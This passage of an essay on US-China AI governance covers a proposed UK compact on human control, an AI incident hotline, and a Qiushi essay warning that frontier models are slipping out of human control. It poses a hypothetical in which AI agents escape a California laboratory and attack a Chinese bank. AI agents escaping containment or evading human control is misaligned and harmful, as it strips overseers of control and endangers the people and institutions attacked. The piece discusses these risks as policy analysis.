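Beijing's agenda worries defenders of free expression. Its 2023 initiative calls on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in internal affairs. Some of this is reasonable, since democracies also want to keep foreign propaganda out of their elections. But a government could cite the same principles to stop a foreign chatbot from describing its prisons. An organisation that based technical standards on them could spread the Chinese practice of treating unwelcome political facts as a safety problem.

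In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026 from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and accidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will pursue it as 2027 president of the G20, which includes the United States, China, Russia and India. The compact could therefore bring in the countries that matter most, but any of them could also weaken it. Independent checks are likely to be the hardest part for the United States and China.

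### Different values and shared dangers

The two governments have begun to talk directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached their understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

There are signs that the Chinese leadership takes loss of control seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It described signs that frontier models were already slipping out of human control and warned that runaway self-improvement might endanger humanity's survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative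 Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to a policy, and China also gains from talk of global risks if it leads to global institutions in Shanghai. But if the fear is genuine, it meets the requirement for a lasting slowdown in the game between leader and laggard.

Democracies have little room to negotiate with China over some uses of AI. The Chinese government wants AI to help it monitor its citizens and restrict what they read. A democracy cannot trade away its own citizens' rights for an agreement, and it has little power to protect the rights of people in China. It can still forbid these uses at home and stop its companies from selling surveillance technology to governments that would abuse it.

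Accidents are a better subject for talks. If AI agents escaped from a laboratory in California and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the American government had ordered the attack. A call on the hotline within an hour could prevent retaliation, and the caller would not have to reveal how the model worked. Both governments would also want to know how the agents had escaped, because the same weakness might exist in their own laboratories.

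Neither the US nor the Chinese government would gain if a small terrorist group used AI to make a virus, so both have reason to test models for this ability before anyone publishes the weights. But China has used the word "terrorism" to justify mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and an agreement that targeted dangerous people could draw democracies into that surveillance. Limiting the agreement to particular weapons would avoid this. The word "safety" also needs care, because the Chinese *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials apply it to political speech as well as accidents.
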